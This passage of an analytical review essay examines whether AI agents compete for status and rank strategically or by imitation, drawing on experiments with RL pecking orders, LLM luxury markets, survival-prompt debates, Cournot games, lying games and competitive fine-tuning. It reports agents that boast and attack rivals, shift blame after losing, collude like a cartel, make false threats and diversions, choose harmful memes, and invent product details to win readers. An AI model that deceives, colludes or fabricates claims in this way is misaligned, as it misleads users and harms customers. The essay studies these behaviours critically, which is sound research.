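None of these studies repeats the six-agent experiment, and no other replication is known. As of May 2026, Rachum's own list of papers included no later work on hierarchies. It is therefore unclear how much the result depends on PPO or on the particular payoffs. Preliminary runs with faster learning were less stable, with agents holding a rank for a while before moving to another.

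### Did the agents seek rank?

The experiment rules out imitation more convincingly than any test on language models could, because the agents had never been exposed to human text and the numbers that identified them had no cultural meaning. The payoffs are enough to explain the result without assuming a drive for status.

Higher rank brought the agents more reward, but this does not show that they pursued rank as a strategy, because an agent can benefit from rank without aiming for it. Each episode ended after one round, so the algorithm evaluated each choice only by its immediate payoff and gave an agent no credit for a fight that made an opponent give way later. Each agent learned five habits, one for each opponent, and did not need to represent the order as a whole.

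A subordinate that did plan ahead might start fighting the agent just above it. Each fight would lower its reward by 8, from −2 to −10. If its rival gives way after five fights, the challenger has lost 40, but from then on it gets 5 instead of −2 whenever the two meet, so it comes out ahead after six such meetings. The rival also has a reason to give way, since as long as the challenger fights, it gets −2 for yielding and −10 for resisting. But the rival may hold out in the hope that the challenger will give up first, much as the chain store fights early entrants to discourage later ones.

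The agents in the experiment could not work this out. Selection in training best explains their behaviour, because training kept the responses that earned reward. If an operator changed the rewards so that fighting was no longer worthwhile, the agents would keep behaving the same way until further training changed them.

Rachum and colleagues suggest using "opponent shaping" algorithms to produce more deliberate competition. These algorithms let an agent take into account how its actions will change what others learn. In a group with a pecking order, such an agent might try to teach the others to rank it highly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* examines more generally whether language-model agents can influence how others learn through interaction alone. An experiment that combined opponent shaping with the Chicken game could show whether agents will accept early losses to gain a higher rank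 later, and whether they stop when that rank no longer benefits them.

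## LLM agents that bid up luxury goods after seeing them on others

Unlike the agents that learned to play Chicken, which had no human text to copy, a language model has read many descriptions of expensive watches and the people who want them, so it might pursue luxury goods simply because people do. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM agents bid much more for such goods when they also went on dates and saw what others were wearing. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, attribute this to a kind of imitation and believe that status symbols arise among people in the same way.

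### Fifty agents, a market and a daily first date

The study simulated 50 residents of Los Angeles for five days. Each resident was an LLM agent with an invented life story and ran on Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small Google model. Some started with about $500 and others with more than $100,000. Each owned one cheap item of clothing.

Every day began with five rounds of trading. The agents could bid for food, gadgets, clothing and accessories, from street tacos to Rolex watches, Chanel handbags and Labubu dolls (toy monsters that many people hang from their bags). Supplies were limited, and prices depended on the agents' bids and the sellers' offers. The researchers sorted the goods into three tiers and counted the top tier as status goods, but the agents didn't see this classification. After trading, a program sent each agent a description of three events in its day. Agents with no food received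 a message that they were starving and sick.

Each agent then went on a first date, with a new partner every day. The program described the meeting and named one randomly chosen piece of clothing or accessory that the partner was wearing. The two agents talked for 80 turns about whatever they liked, and each then reflected on the date. All of this went into the agent's memory and could affect its bids the next day.

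In the control condition, agents traded for the same 25 rounds but had no dates or daily events. Another version with daily events but no dates gave results similar to the control, so the dates seem to have caused the difference. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition, including two further experiments, one with fixed prices and one with invented brands.

| Condition | Status goods as a share of purchases | Status goods as a share of bids |
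|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | about 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

Specific possessions came up in about half of the agents' conversations, though nobody had told the agents to discuss them. The agents rarely talked like social climbers and often criticised consumerism. On one date, an agent blamed "late-stage capitalism" for manipulating people's desires. Someone who read only the conversations might have expected the agents to buy fewer handbags than they did.

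### A doll that sold better as its price rose

In the runs with dates, the prices of some status goods rose sharply. The good that became most expensive varied from run to run. In one run, a Beanie Baby that the researchers had included as a cheap substitute for the Labubu doll went from $9 to $200.

To find out how the agents responded to prices, Cross and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity demanded when the price rises by 1%. They fitted an equation of the form

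ln Q = α + ε ln P,

where Q is the quantity, P is the price and ε is the elasticity. It is normally negative, because people buy less when prices go up. Food had an elasticity of −3.08, so a 10% rise in its price went with a fall of about 25% in the quantity demanded. For the Labubu doll, the elasticity was +1.45, so a 10% rise in price went with an increase of about 15%.

A Veblen good is one that people want more because it is expensive. It is named after Thorstein Veblen, who described such spending in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). Cross and colleagues call the doll a textbook case. But mid- and high-tier clothing and accessories had an average elasticity of −6.64, so the doll was an exception even among fashionable goods. Testing many items separately also makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance.

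A positive estimate doesn't show that higher prices attracted buyers either. Suppose the agents would buy ten dolls at $20 or five at $30 on Monday, but twenty at $20 or fifteen at $30 on Tuesday, after an evening of dates. If sellers charge $20 on Monday and $30 on Tuesday, sales rise from ten to fifteen and the equation gives an elasticity of +1, even though a higher price would have reduced sales on either day.

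Language models can also respond to prices in ways that people don't. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a shopper who sees one of 40 grocery products at a given price. About 1,000 people answered similar questions. The people became less willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers' willingness first rose and then fell. At higher prices, the model's answers also implied that the shopper had paid more last time and that competing products cost more. Cross and colleagues' agents could remember earlier trades, so they had less to guess, but they might still have treated a high price as information about the doll.

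Cross and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with all prices held at their starting level. Demand for status goods rose to 45% of bids and 48% of purchases, whereas it should have fallen if rising prices had attracted the agents. The dates apparently created the demand, which then pushed up prices, and the higher prices kept some agents from buying. If the same is true of the doll, its popularity caused its high price, so the doll isn't a Veblen good in the strict sense.

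The experiment is weaker evidence about high prices in general. A Chanel handbag is still expensive when its price can't rise, so buying one can still show that its owner is rich. To rule out this attraction, the researchers would have to start some runs with luxury goods priced the same as ordinary ones.

### Costly signalling

Cross and colleagues want to replace costly signalling theory, in which showing that one is rich plays a central part. According to this theory, a display can prove a hidden quality if the display is too great a burden for those who lack that quality. The biologist Amotz Zahavi applied this idea to animals. A peacock's tail is a burden, so a male that survives with a large one must be fit, and peahens can rely on the tail when they choose a mate.

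The same reasoning applies to a handbag. Suppose that being taken for a rich person is worth 5 to anyone, in whatever units measure wellbeing. Paying for the bag costs a rich person 1 and a poor person 10, because the poor person has to give up necessities. Rich people then gain 4 by buying it, while poor people would lose 5, so only the rich buy it and observers can trust it. If the price falls until the bag costs a poor person only 3, everyone buys it and it no longer proves anything. In general, a signal separates the two groups if

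cost to the rich < benefit of being taken for rich < cost to the poor.

This makes the purchase a strategy, since the buyer pays only to be taken for rich.

Cross and colleagues object that cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for a status symbol. Accents, slang and team colours cost almost nothing but still show who belongs to a group, and expensive clothes can go out of fashion while still expensive. They also argue that the theory can explain why people keep wearing neckties once a necktie marks them as professional, but not why neckties rather than sashes became the custom.

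The fixed-price experiment is evidence against rising prices as the attraction, but the agents could still have been strategic. *Identity Signaling with Social Capital* (2012) models people who choose what to consume partly because others infer from it who they are and treat them accordingly. Such people may have strategic reasons to choose even a cheap item if the right people recognise what it signals.

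### Doing what a person like me would do

Cross and colleagues draw their explanation from a theory that Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues first set out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). Its latest version is *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). The theory treats a person as something like a language model trained on a culture. In this view, people act by continuing a pattern, as if asking themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this.

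For example, an agent playing Alice sees an apple and a banana. If it remembers that Alice is hungry and likes apples, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If it also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. The agent can choose without comparing the value of the two fruits.

In the market, each memory of someone wearing a Chanel handbag makes it seem more normal to own one. Cross and colleagues write this as

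p(aₛ | c, mₛ) > p(aₛ | c),

which means that an agent in context c is more likely to take a status-signalling action aₛ if it has memories mₛ of others doing so. Its purchase then becomes a memory for someone else, so a fashion can grow from a few early purchases. These probably came from the model's prior taste for luxury, since some agents bought status goods even without dates.

A later part of the study supports the idea that agents pick up tastes from each other. On the sixth day, the researchers introduced "influencer" agents, whose prompts told them to dismiss mainstream luxury as inauthentic and praise either hipster or streetwear items, which had just come onto the market. Demand rose for the style they praised. In one run with hipster influencers, a vintage film camera received 54 bids on the tenth day and sold for up to $6,100. But the Chanel handbag remained expensive, perhaps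 because the agents still remembered earlier praise for it. People can pick up fashions in a similar way. One person interviewed by the University of Colorado Boulder became interested in Labubu dolls only after the K-pop star Lisa began carrying one at her concerts.

Copying can produce useful behaviour without any calculation. Leibo and colleagues cite research on Hadza bow makers, whose bows provide most of the meat their people eat. Expert makers didn't understand some of the trade-offs in the design, and most explained their choices with phrases like "it is the Hadza way". Similarly, someone may buy the right clothes for a date without knowing why they work.

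Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, but they think that weighing up options and choosing the best is itself a practice people learn from their culture. For example, if a prompt says that the goal is to maximise quarterly profits, a model trained on business writing will continue with actions that raise profits. They claim that this single mechanism explains everything that theories of reward explain, and is simpler.

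This claim makes the theory hard to test, because it can describe both an agent that copies carelessly and one that plans carefully as completing a pattern. Postlewaite made a similar complaint about economists who can assume any desire. The two agents still behave differently. An agent that learned from books how to pursue profits is following a strategy if it changes course when its actions stop being profitable, whatever mechanism produces its decisions.

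### Were the agents seeking status?

Impressing a date brought the agents no stated payoff. The program assigned the next partner regardless of what an agent wore, and dressing well earned no extra money or goods. An agent might receive compliments, but it was not instructed to seek them. The agents still bought more status goods when they had dates, as one would expect from imitation. If they were acting strategically instead, they must have expected benefits that never came. That is possible, since five dates gave them little chance to discover the mistake.

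People's motives for buying status goods can be similarly unclear. *On the value of modesty* (2022) describes a field experiment in Indonesia in which people were more likely to buy a credit card called "platinum" than a plain card with identical benefits. They may have enjoyed the label, hoped that others would treat them better, or chosen what they thought successful people carry.

The agents' personas complicate the matter further. An agent playing a single person in Los Angeles may choose its clothes carefully because that person hopes for a relationship. This would look strategic within the story, but of the four explanations it would still count as imitation, because the agent itself has nothing to gain.

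The experiment's design also encouraged imitation. Before an agent acted, the program prompted it to say what kind of situation it was in, what kind of person it was, and what a person like it would do there. The study therefore shows how agents behave when prompted to consult a role, but it can't show that they would do so on their own.

It is also unclear what the agents were imitating. The control condition had no dates, so the agents lacked both the sight of other people's clothes and the reason to dress well. Someone with a first date every evening may buy a smart jacket without having seen anyone else's. The program also singled out one item the partner was wearing, in sentences such as "Olivia Perez is wearing a Rolex Watch". A detail like this usually matters in a story, so the agents may have given it more attention than a person on a real date would.

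A model might even recognise what the researchers are looking for. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which reviews 576 studies of simulated societies, reports that six recent models identified the purpose of the experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. When its researchers reproduced five well-known experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often vanished or reversed. Gemma-3-27B is weaker than those six models and may be worse at guessing, but a market for Rolexes followed by a first date makes the experiment's purpose fairly obvious.

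#### What invented brands rule out

The experiment with invented brands comes closest to testing a status marker that has no cultural meaning. The agents could buy a "Serrurier Juliette Handbag" or an "Auric Meridian Watch". Dates increased purchases of status goods by about the same proportion as with real brands, so the agents didn't need to know the brands. Bids increased less, from 19% to 33%, compared with about 12% to 31% for real brands, so brand knowledge may have had some effect.

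But the experiment removed only knowledge of particular brands, not general knowledge of luxury. The invented goods kept the price levels of the real ones and came with similar advertising, so a model with no knowledge of Serrurier can still infer that an expensive handbag with a French name is meant to be a luxury.

The Labubu doll was even less likely to be new to the model. Cross and colleagues point out that the doll's worldwide success in 2025 came after the model's main training data ended, but Exame's *O fim dos Labubus?* (2026) says it already dominated handbags and social media in 2024, so the model may have read about it.

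In another experiment, the agents chose one of five colours for a social media banner. Agents with personas from Kerala in India chose green more than 70% of the time even without dates, and more often with them. The Los Angeles agents' choices varied more, but dates moved them towards green too. A colour that served no purpose could therefore catch on, although the personas already influenced which one the agents preferred. Choosing the same colour as others also brought an agent closer to a group but did not raise its rank, so the result concerns conformity more than status.

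A model's idea of a type of person can also strongly affect what it buys. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* reports that Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University tested 13 models in a study that had not yet been peer reviewed. Eight of the models recommended more expensive products to richer users. Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights to rich users that cost $208 more on average. No date or rival would see the ticket, so a wish for status can't explain the difference. The models may have assumed that rich people buy expensive flights, much as Cross and colleagues' agents may have assumed that people on dates wear expensive watches.

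The other two explanations have less support. The model's weights did not change during the simulation, so no selection took place then, although earlier training may have favoured agreeable or fashionable behaviour. An agent with a drive for rank might also have bought status goods for dates, but the results don't require such a drive. Nobody ranked the agents, and "status goods" was the researchers' name for an expensive tier.

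### How to separate strategy from imitation

The simplest improvement would be to test the effect of seeing others' clothes separately from the effect of having one's own clothes seen. In one version, an agent would see what its dates wear but they wouldn't see what it wears, and in another, the reverse would be true. The agents would have to know which version they were in. In the table, "strategy" assumes the agent expects its dates to treat it better if it owns status goods, and "copying" means it buys what it has seen others own.

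| The agent sees others' goods | Others see the agent's goods | Strategy | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | More status goods | More status goods |
| Yes | No | No change | More status goods |
| No | Yes | More status goods | No change |
| No | No | No change | No change |

In a laboratory experiment, Banuri and Nguyen (2022, *Borrowing to keep up (with the Joneses)*) found that people consumed more when others could see their consumption and it also reflected their ability. Researchers could vary these two conditions for LLM agents, for example by reserving some visible goods for agents that did well at a task and handing out others at random.

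The third row of the table doesn't distinguish strategy from playing a role, because an agent playing a person on a date may dress up for an audience without expecting to gain anything. A better test would pay agents for choosing differently from their dates. Suppose most dates carry luxury handbags, but each agent receives $100 from its date if it carries a plain canvas bag and nothing if it carries a luxury one. No prompt explains this rule, so the agents have to learn it from their own results. A strategic agent should switch to canvas once it notices the pattern, while an agent that copies its dates should keep bidding for luxury bags. If the researchers later reversed the payments without changing what the dates carried, the strategic agent should switch back.

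The researchers would also have to vary how they prompt the agents to think. One group could answer the usual three questions about their role, a second could list their options and the likely consequences, and a third could receive no questions at all. If only the first group pursued luxury goods, the questions would probably be the cause. Removing the human personas would show how much of the behaviour depends on the agents playing people from Los Angeles.

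Finally, the goods should not hint at luxury. They could have names like "item 14", identical descriptions and equal starting prices, and dates would respond favourably to some of them, chosen at random. The researchers could then see whether agents compete for an item only while it changes how their dates treat them.

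## How LLM agents behave when they are told they are rivals

In some experiments, unlike in the luxury market, researchers tell the agents that they are competing and compare their behaviour with and without this announcement. Agents boast and attack each other more when they read that only one of them can win. It is much harder to establish whether the prize or the wording causes this.

### A debate with one survivor

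In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told each language model agent in a debate that it was in a zero-sum game with one winner, that it could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and that otherwise it would get nothing and lose its place on the platform. They also told it that its first priority was to complete the task. The agents had neutral names such as "Agent A" and no personas. In the control condition, the same models debated without the contest rules.

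The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, all leading models in mid-2025. A larger group added GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT-4o, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1. The agents had to answer difficult search questions, develop research proposals or write short persuasive essays.

Another language model graded every contribution for boasting, inflammatory tone, attacks on rivals and flattery. The rivalry score in the table is the average of these four grades. The researchers measured drift by comparing each answer with the topic and testing whether the similarity changed from round to round. Their published formula counts any significant trend as drift, so it could include answers that moved closer to the topic. Each cell shows the results for the group of four in the ordinary debate, the debate with the survival prompt, and the debate with both the survival prompt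 and a neutral judge.

| Task | Rivalry score | Accuracy or factuality | Drift from the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0.07 → 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.24 → 0.20 → 0.10 | 15% → 30% → 0% |
| Research proposals | 0.25 → 1.15 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.10 → 0.21 | 25% → 18% → 5% |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 → 1.18 → 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.26 → 0.36 | 15% → 81% → 9% |

The survival prompt raised the rivalry score on every task, by far the most on the two tasks with no correct answer. In the essays, the grade for boasting rose from 0.50 to 1.80 and the grade for attacks from 0.14 to 1.17, while flattery hardly changed. The essays and proposals also became much less factual. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 24% to 20% for the group of four agents, and the group of ten still reached 23% under the survival prompt.

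The neutral judge scored the proposals after each round and advised the agents on how to improve them. This cut the rivalry score by 40% to 58% and made the essays and proposals more factual, though not as factual as in the ordinary debate. But accuracy on the search questions fell to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires. They don't report an ordinary debate with a judge, so the judge might have had the same effect on agents that weren't rivals.

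A biased judge, which praised one agent whatever it proposed, led several models to use more flattery. Flattery could not change that judge's preference, but the agents may not have had this information.

In another version, the agents voted for the worst proposal in each round, and the group shrank as agents were eliminated. They boasted less in their essays than when the prompt only threatened removal (1.03 versus 1.80). The votes also gave the agents feedback on quality, which may have calmed them. However, they expressed more ambition while voting over three rounds. Part of this increase may reflect which models remained, since Claude Opus 4 was usually eliminated first.

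The researchers also asked the agents about their conduct, telling each one once that it had won and once that it had lost. When told they had lost, the models in the group of four accepted their punishment at least 98% of the time. In the group of ten, which answered a more detailed questionnaire, the same four models accepted it at most 8% of the time and otherwise accused someone else of behaving worse. Because the answers differed so much between the two groups, they are poor evidence of what the agents wanted.

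### Two games in which restraint pays

In Ma and colleagues' debates, only one debater could win. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied games in which agents compete but can all gain by holding back. Their agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro.

In the resource-allocation game, each agent bids for part of a fixed resource, receives a share equal to its share of all bids, and pays what it bid. This is the contest formula from the economic models, except that the operator collects the bids. Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and gains 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

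In a Cournot game, firms decide how much to produce, and all of them sell at one market price that falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms earn 15 minus their total output on each unit they sell. If they produce x₁ and x₂, the first firm's profit is

x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂).

If the other firm produces x₂, a firm's best reply is to produce (15 − x₂)/2. In equilibrium, each firm produces 5. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75, or 7.5 in total. The last row of the table shows why this restraint is hard to maintain.

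| Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 5.625 | 3.75 | 31.6 | 21.1 |

Yao and colleagues' agents started at 5 each. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, a quarter below equilibrium. The researchers described such steps by the weight θ that an agent appears to put on its rival's profit, where

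15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θx₂ = 0.

θ is 0 at equilibrium and 1 at full cooperation. When the first agent cut its output to 4 while its rival still produced 5, its θ was 0.4. A selfish agent may also hold back now to earn more later, so a positive θ doesn't show that the agent cares about its rival. When agents cooperate this way, customers face a cartel that keeps output low and prices high.

The agents also punished rivals for raising output and forgave them for cutting it. When the researchers made the rival produce 5.625, the agent raised its own output to 5, and when they cut the rival's output to 2.5, it went back to 3.75. Cooperation broke down near the end of the game. In one run, an agent produced 4.5 in the ninth round, and output in the final round was 5.25, the best reply to 4.5. An agent that cooperates only for the sake of future rounds should behave like this, just as an ordinary chain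 store stops fighting in the last town.

The prompt largely determined whether the agents cooperated. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore future ones converged on equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total profit over several rounds changed their actions slowly and cautiously. Agents given no information about the number of rounds wavered between short-term and long-term play. In the resource game, Yao and colleagues also explained to the agents that everyone would gain from lower bids, and advised them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents then came close to the cooperative outcome, but they were following a strategy the researchers had given them. It is unclear whether the Cournot agents that reached 3.75 were given similar advice.

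When the market was worth much more to one agent than to the other, both switched to selfish play. In larger groups, agents that saw only the total output behaved erratically, even though they could calculate their profits from it. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents care about fairness. But an agent that sees only the total can't tell which rival stopped cooperating, and that would hamper a purely selfish agent too.

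Other models show less foresight. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but did not reduce their contributions in a round they knew was the last. Teo concludes that the models recall a style of play that suits the type of game instead of working out what the particular situation requires. These models are older and fairly small, so more capable ones may behave differently.

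An agent may also gain influence over others that share its aim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that one of about 1,200 OpenAI agents with a common aim came to assign work to many of the others.

### False threats in a sustainability game

Rivals may also gain by misleading each other. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a game about industry, armies and a shared biosphere. An agent could attack a neighbour with a smaller army and take some of its industry. Agents that survived 40 turns won together, and an agent that eliminated all the others won alone. If the agents used up the biosphere, they all lost.

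In most runs, agents could announce whom they would attack next, or that they would attack nobody. When nobody had told the agents that they could lie, 44% of the announcements did not match the agent's next move, compared with 65% when they had explicit permission to lie.

Only 0.4% to 2% of the agents' announcements were promises of peace followed by an attack. Most false announcements were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. When agents were allowed to lie, diversions rose from 17% to 34%, but bluffs rose only modestly.

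A false threat can be good strategy, because a neighbour that expects an attack may build an army instead of attacking others. But an agent may also change its mind after an announcement, perhaps because it has lost soldiers or its target has become stronger. The study counts both bluffs and changes of plan as lies, so 44% probably overestimates deliberate deception.

The agents did not lie less overall when their neighbours could see how truthful they had been, although they broke even fewer promises of peace. An agent that lies strategically should become more careful once lying damages its credibility. Every version of the game included rivalry, so the study can't show how often the same agents would make false announcements without it. The researchers produced the study at a five-day workshop and describe their setting as simplified.

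*Evolving Deception* (2026) offers some evidence that agents lie more than is useful to them. Agents that bid against one another deceived by default. When they had permission to deceive, their bids were more deceptive, but they didn't win more often.

### What the wording changes

LLM agents appear to respond to how a game is described as well as to its incentives. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares games that have the same payoffs but different stories. Across three models and four games, cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher when the story was about sharing between friends than when it was about business. The exact figure is uncertain because it was recalculated from reconstructed results of earlier research.

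Stating payoffs as numbers can also change how models behave. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models facing realistic dilemmas chose the equilibrium action 7.7 percentage points more often when the researchers added explicit payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the researchers removed the story and left only this game's payoffs, the models chose betrayal about 91% of the time. The payoffs may have made the incentives clearer, or the models may have reproduced the well-known answer to a textbook exercise.

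However, models don't always behave as their labels suggest. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that Qwen and Grok cooperated more when the prompt gave them a selfish persona than when it gave them a cooperative one, at every level of stakes.

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of a contest's rules from those of its tone. Their agents chose internet memes to post in a simulated market and knew that harmful ones might be removed. When agents had to reach a financial target to stay in the market, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%. Sakib and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the elimination rule, not to threatening language or the reward.

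This result suggests that dramatic wording isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted to survive. Three of the models recommended harmful memes about 9 points more often when advising a client than when investing for themselves. The increase under pressure also appeared in the first round, before the agents could have learned which investments did well. In tournaments between agents, those that avoided harmful memes generally finished higher, so choosing harmful memes was a poor strategy, if it was a strategy at all.

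### Why a stated rivalry is a weak test of strategy

An agent that reads "There is only one winner" learns about an incentive, but it also recognises a situation that is common in its training text. In many election campaigns, talent shows and survival dramas, contestants praise themselves and belittle their rivals. The agent may boast because it expects boasting to help it win, or because contestants in such stories usually boast.

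Ma and colleagues' results fit both explanations, strategy and imitation. A strategic agent should boast more in an essay than in a search for a fact, because style is more likely to sway the evaluator when there is no correct answer. But an agent that only imitates should also make grander claims in persuasive writing. A neutral judge could reduce boasting either by making it less useful or by adding sober criticism to the text that the agents continue. Earlier training may also have rewarded a boastful style, which the experiment could not detect.

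The debates gave little evidence of whether the agents were competing strategically, because the agents could not learn over repeated contests whether losing had consequences. Researchers could test this by running many debates in a row and letting the agents remember the results. One group would not be told of any rivalry, but only the agent whose proposal won would get extra computing time for its next task. Another group would read the survival prompt, but every loser would return for the next debate with the same resources as the winner. Strategic agents should become more competitive in the first group once they notice the prize, and less competitive in the second once they notice that losing has no consequences. Agents that are only playing the role the prompt suggests should compete mainly in the second group, however often the losers return.

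## Language models trained to win an audience

The debaters who were told that only one of them would survive may have boasted because of that wording. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) built the competition into the training and left rivals out of the prompt. Their models wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Simulated readers chose between the texts, and the researchers trained the models on the winning ones. The trained models won over more readers, but in most settings they also made more misleading or inflammatory claims.

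### Two drafts and twenty readers

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each task, they took 1,024 real items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The items were Amazon descriptions of electronics, biographies of US congressional candidates, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

In training, a model wrote two messages about the same item, reasoning before each. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 readers with different personas, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader commented on both messages and chose the one it would buy from, vote for or like.

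The researchers compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they threw away the message that lost the majority vote and trained the model to reproduce the winner and the reasoning behind it. If a is the item and m the winning message, this training minimises

−log π(m | a),

where π is the probability that the model writes m, so similar messages become more likely in future. The other method, text feedback, adds a second exercise in which the model learns to predict what each of the 20 readers thought of the two messages. El and Zou hoped that this would teach the model which parts of a message had worked.

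The prompts never mentioned a rival, and they included instructions to be honest. The sales prompt, for example, called for a pitch that encouraged customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". The other two required the model to stay faithful to the biography or the facts.

The larger GPT-4o checked the test messages for misconduct. It judged whether a pitch would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, whether a speech used charged populist language such as "take back", and whether a post encouraged unsafe or illegal acts. It also flagged speeches and posts as disinformation if they contained any figure missing from the source. When people checked 20 messages for each of these five tests, they mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but it had missed four of the ten posts they thought encouraged unsafe acts.

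### Small gains and low base rates

El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% rise in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

The gains and the increases in misconduct are measured on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split when the trained model competes with its untrained version, so a 6.3% rise in sales means that readers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The increases in misconduct are relative to the original rates, which were often very low. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing was an increase from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, about three more per thousand. Disinformation on social media rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

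Only the social media pair comes from a single model and method. In sales, Llama gained 6.3 points from rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deception came from text feedback, where its gain was 5.9 points. In the elections, Llama gained 4.9 points, but the increases in disinformation and populism came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. The table groups the results by model. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

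| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Type of misconduct | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0%, 29.9% |
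| Elections, Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| | | Populism | 23.0% | 24.5%, 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7%, 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.2%, 1.4% |

Misconduct increased in nine of the ten rows, but some of the increases are too small to mean much. Llama's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, and when GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times, the rates ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%. Chance is much less likely to explain the increase in Qwen's posts flagged as disinformation, from about 17 to 49.

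In the remaining row, Llama's social media posts won more likes while containing less disinformation. The pattern also weakened when El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more readers, usually by a larger margin. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in the elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. El and Zou's conclusion that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment" is therefore too strong.

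Their labels also cover very different kinds of conduct. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description named no material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. This error may have happened because the trained model used more figures, since the untrained model's post gave none. The labels also cover populist language, which need not be false.

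The instruction to stay truthful did not prevent these changes, probably because training never rewarded the model for following it. The readers judged only the messages, so a reader who liked the mention of soft silicone could not know that the model had made it up.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. In 925 choices between pitches for 49 products, people preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treats the 925 choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people judging the same products, so the result is less certain than it looks. These people couldn't check the claims either, and never received a product that failed to match its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise fabrications.

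### Why a slight preference is enough

This kind of training can spread exaggeration even if readers prefer it only slightly. Suppose 2% of a model's drafts contain an invented detail, and each reader has a 55% chance of preferring such a draft to an honest one. If 20 readers vote independently between the two and a coin toss settles ties, the draft with the invented detail wins about 67% of the time, because a majority vote magnifies a small preference.

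If a share p of drafts contain an invented detail and such a draft beats an honest one with probability w, then the share among the winning drafts is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1).

The first term covers cases where both drafts contain an invented detail, and the second covers cases where only one does. With p at 2% and w at 67%, about 2.7% of the winners contain an invented detail. A model that reproduced the winners exactly would therefore invent details a third more often after one round of training. El and Zou ran only one round, but if they repeated the procedure and the readers' preference stayed the same, more than half the drafts would contain an invented detail after 13 rounds.

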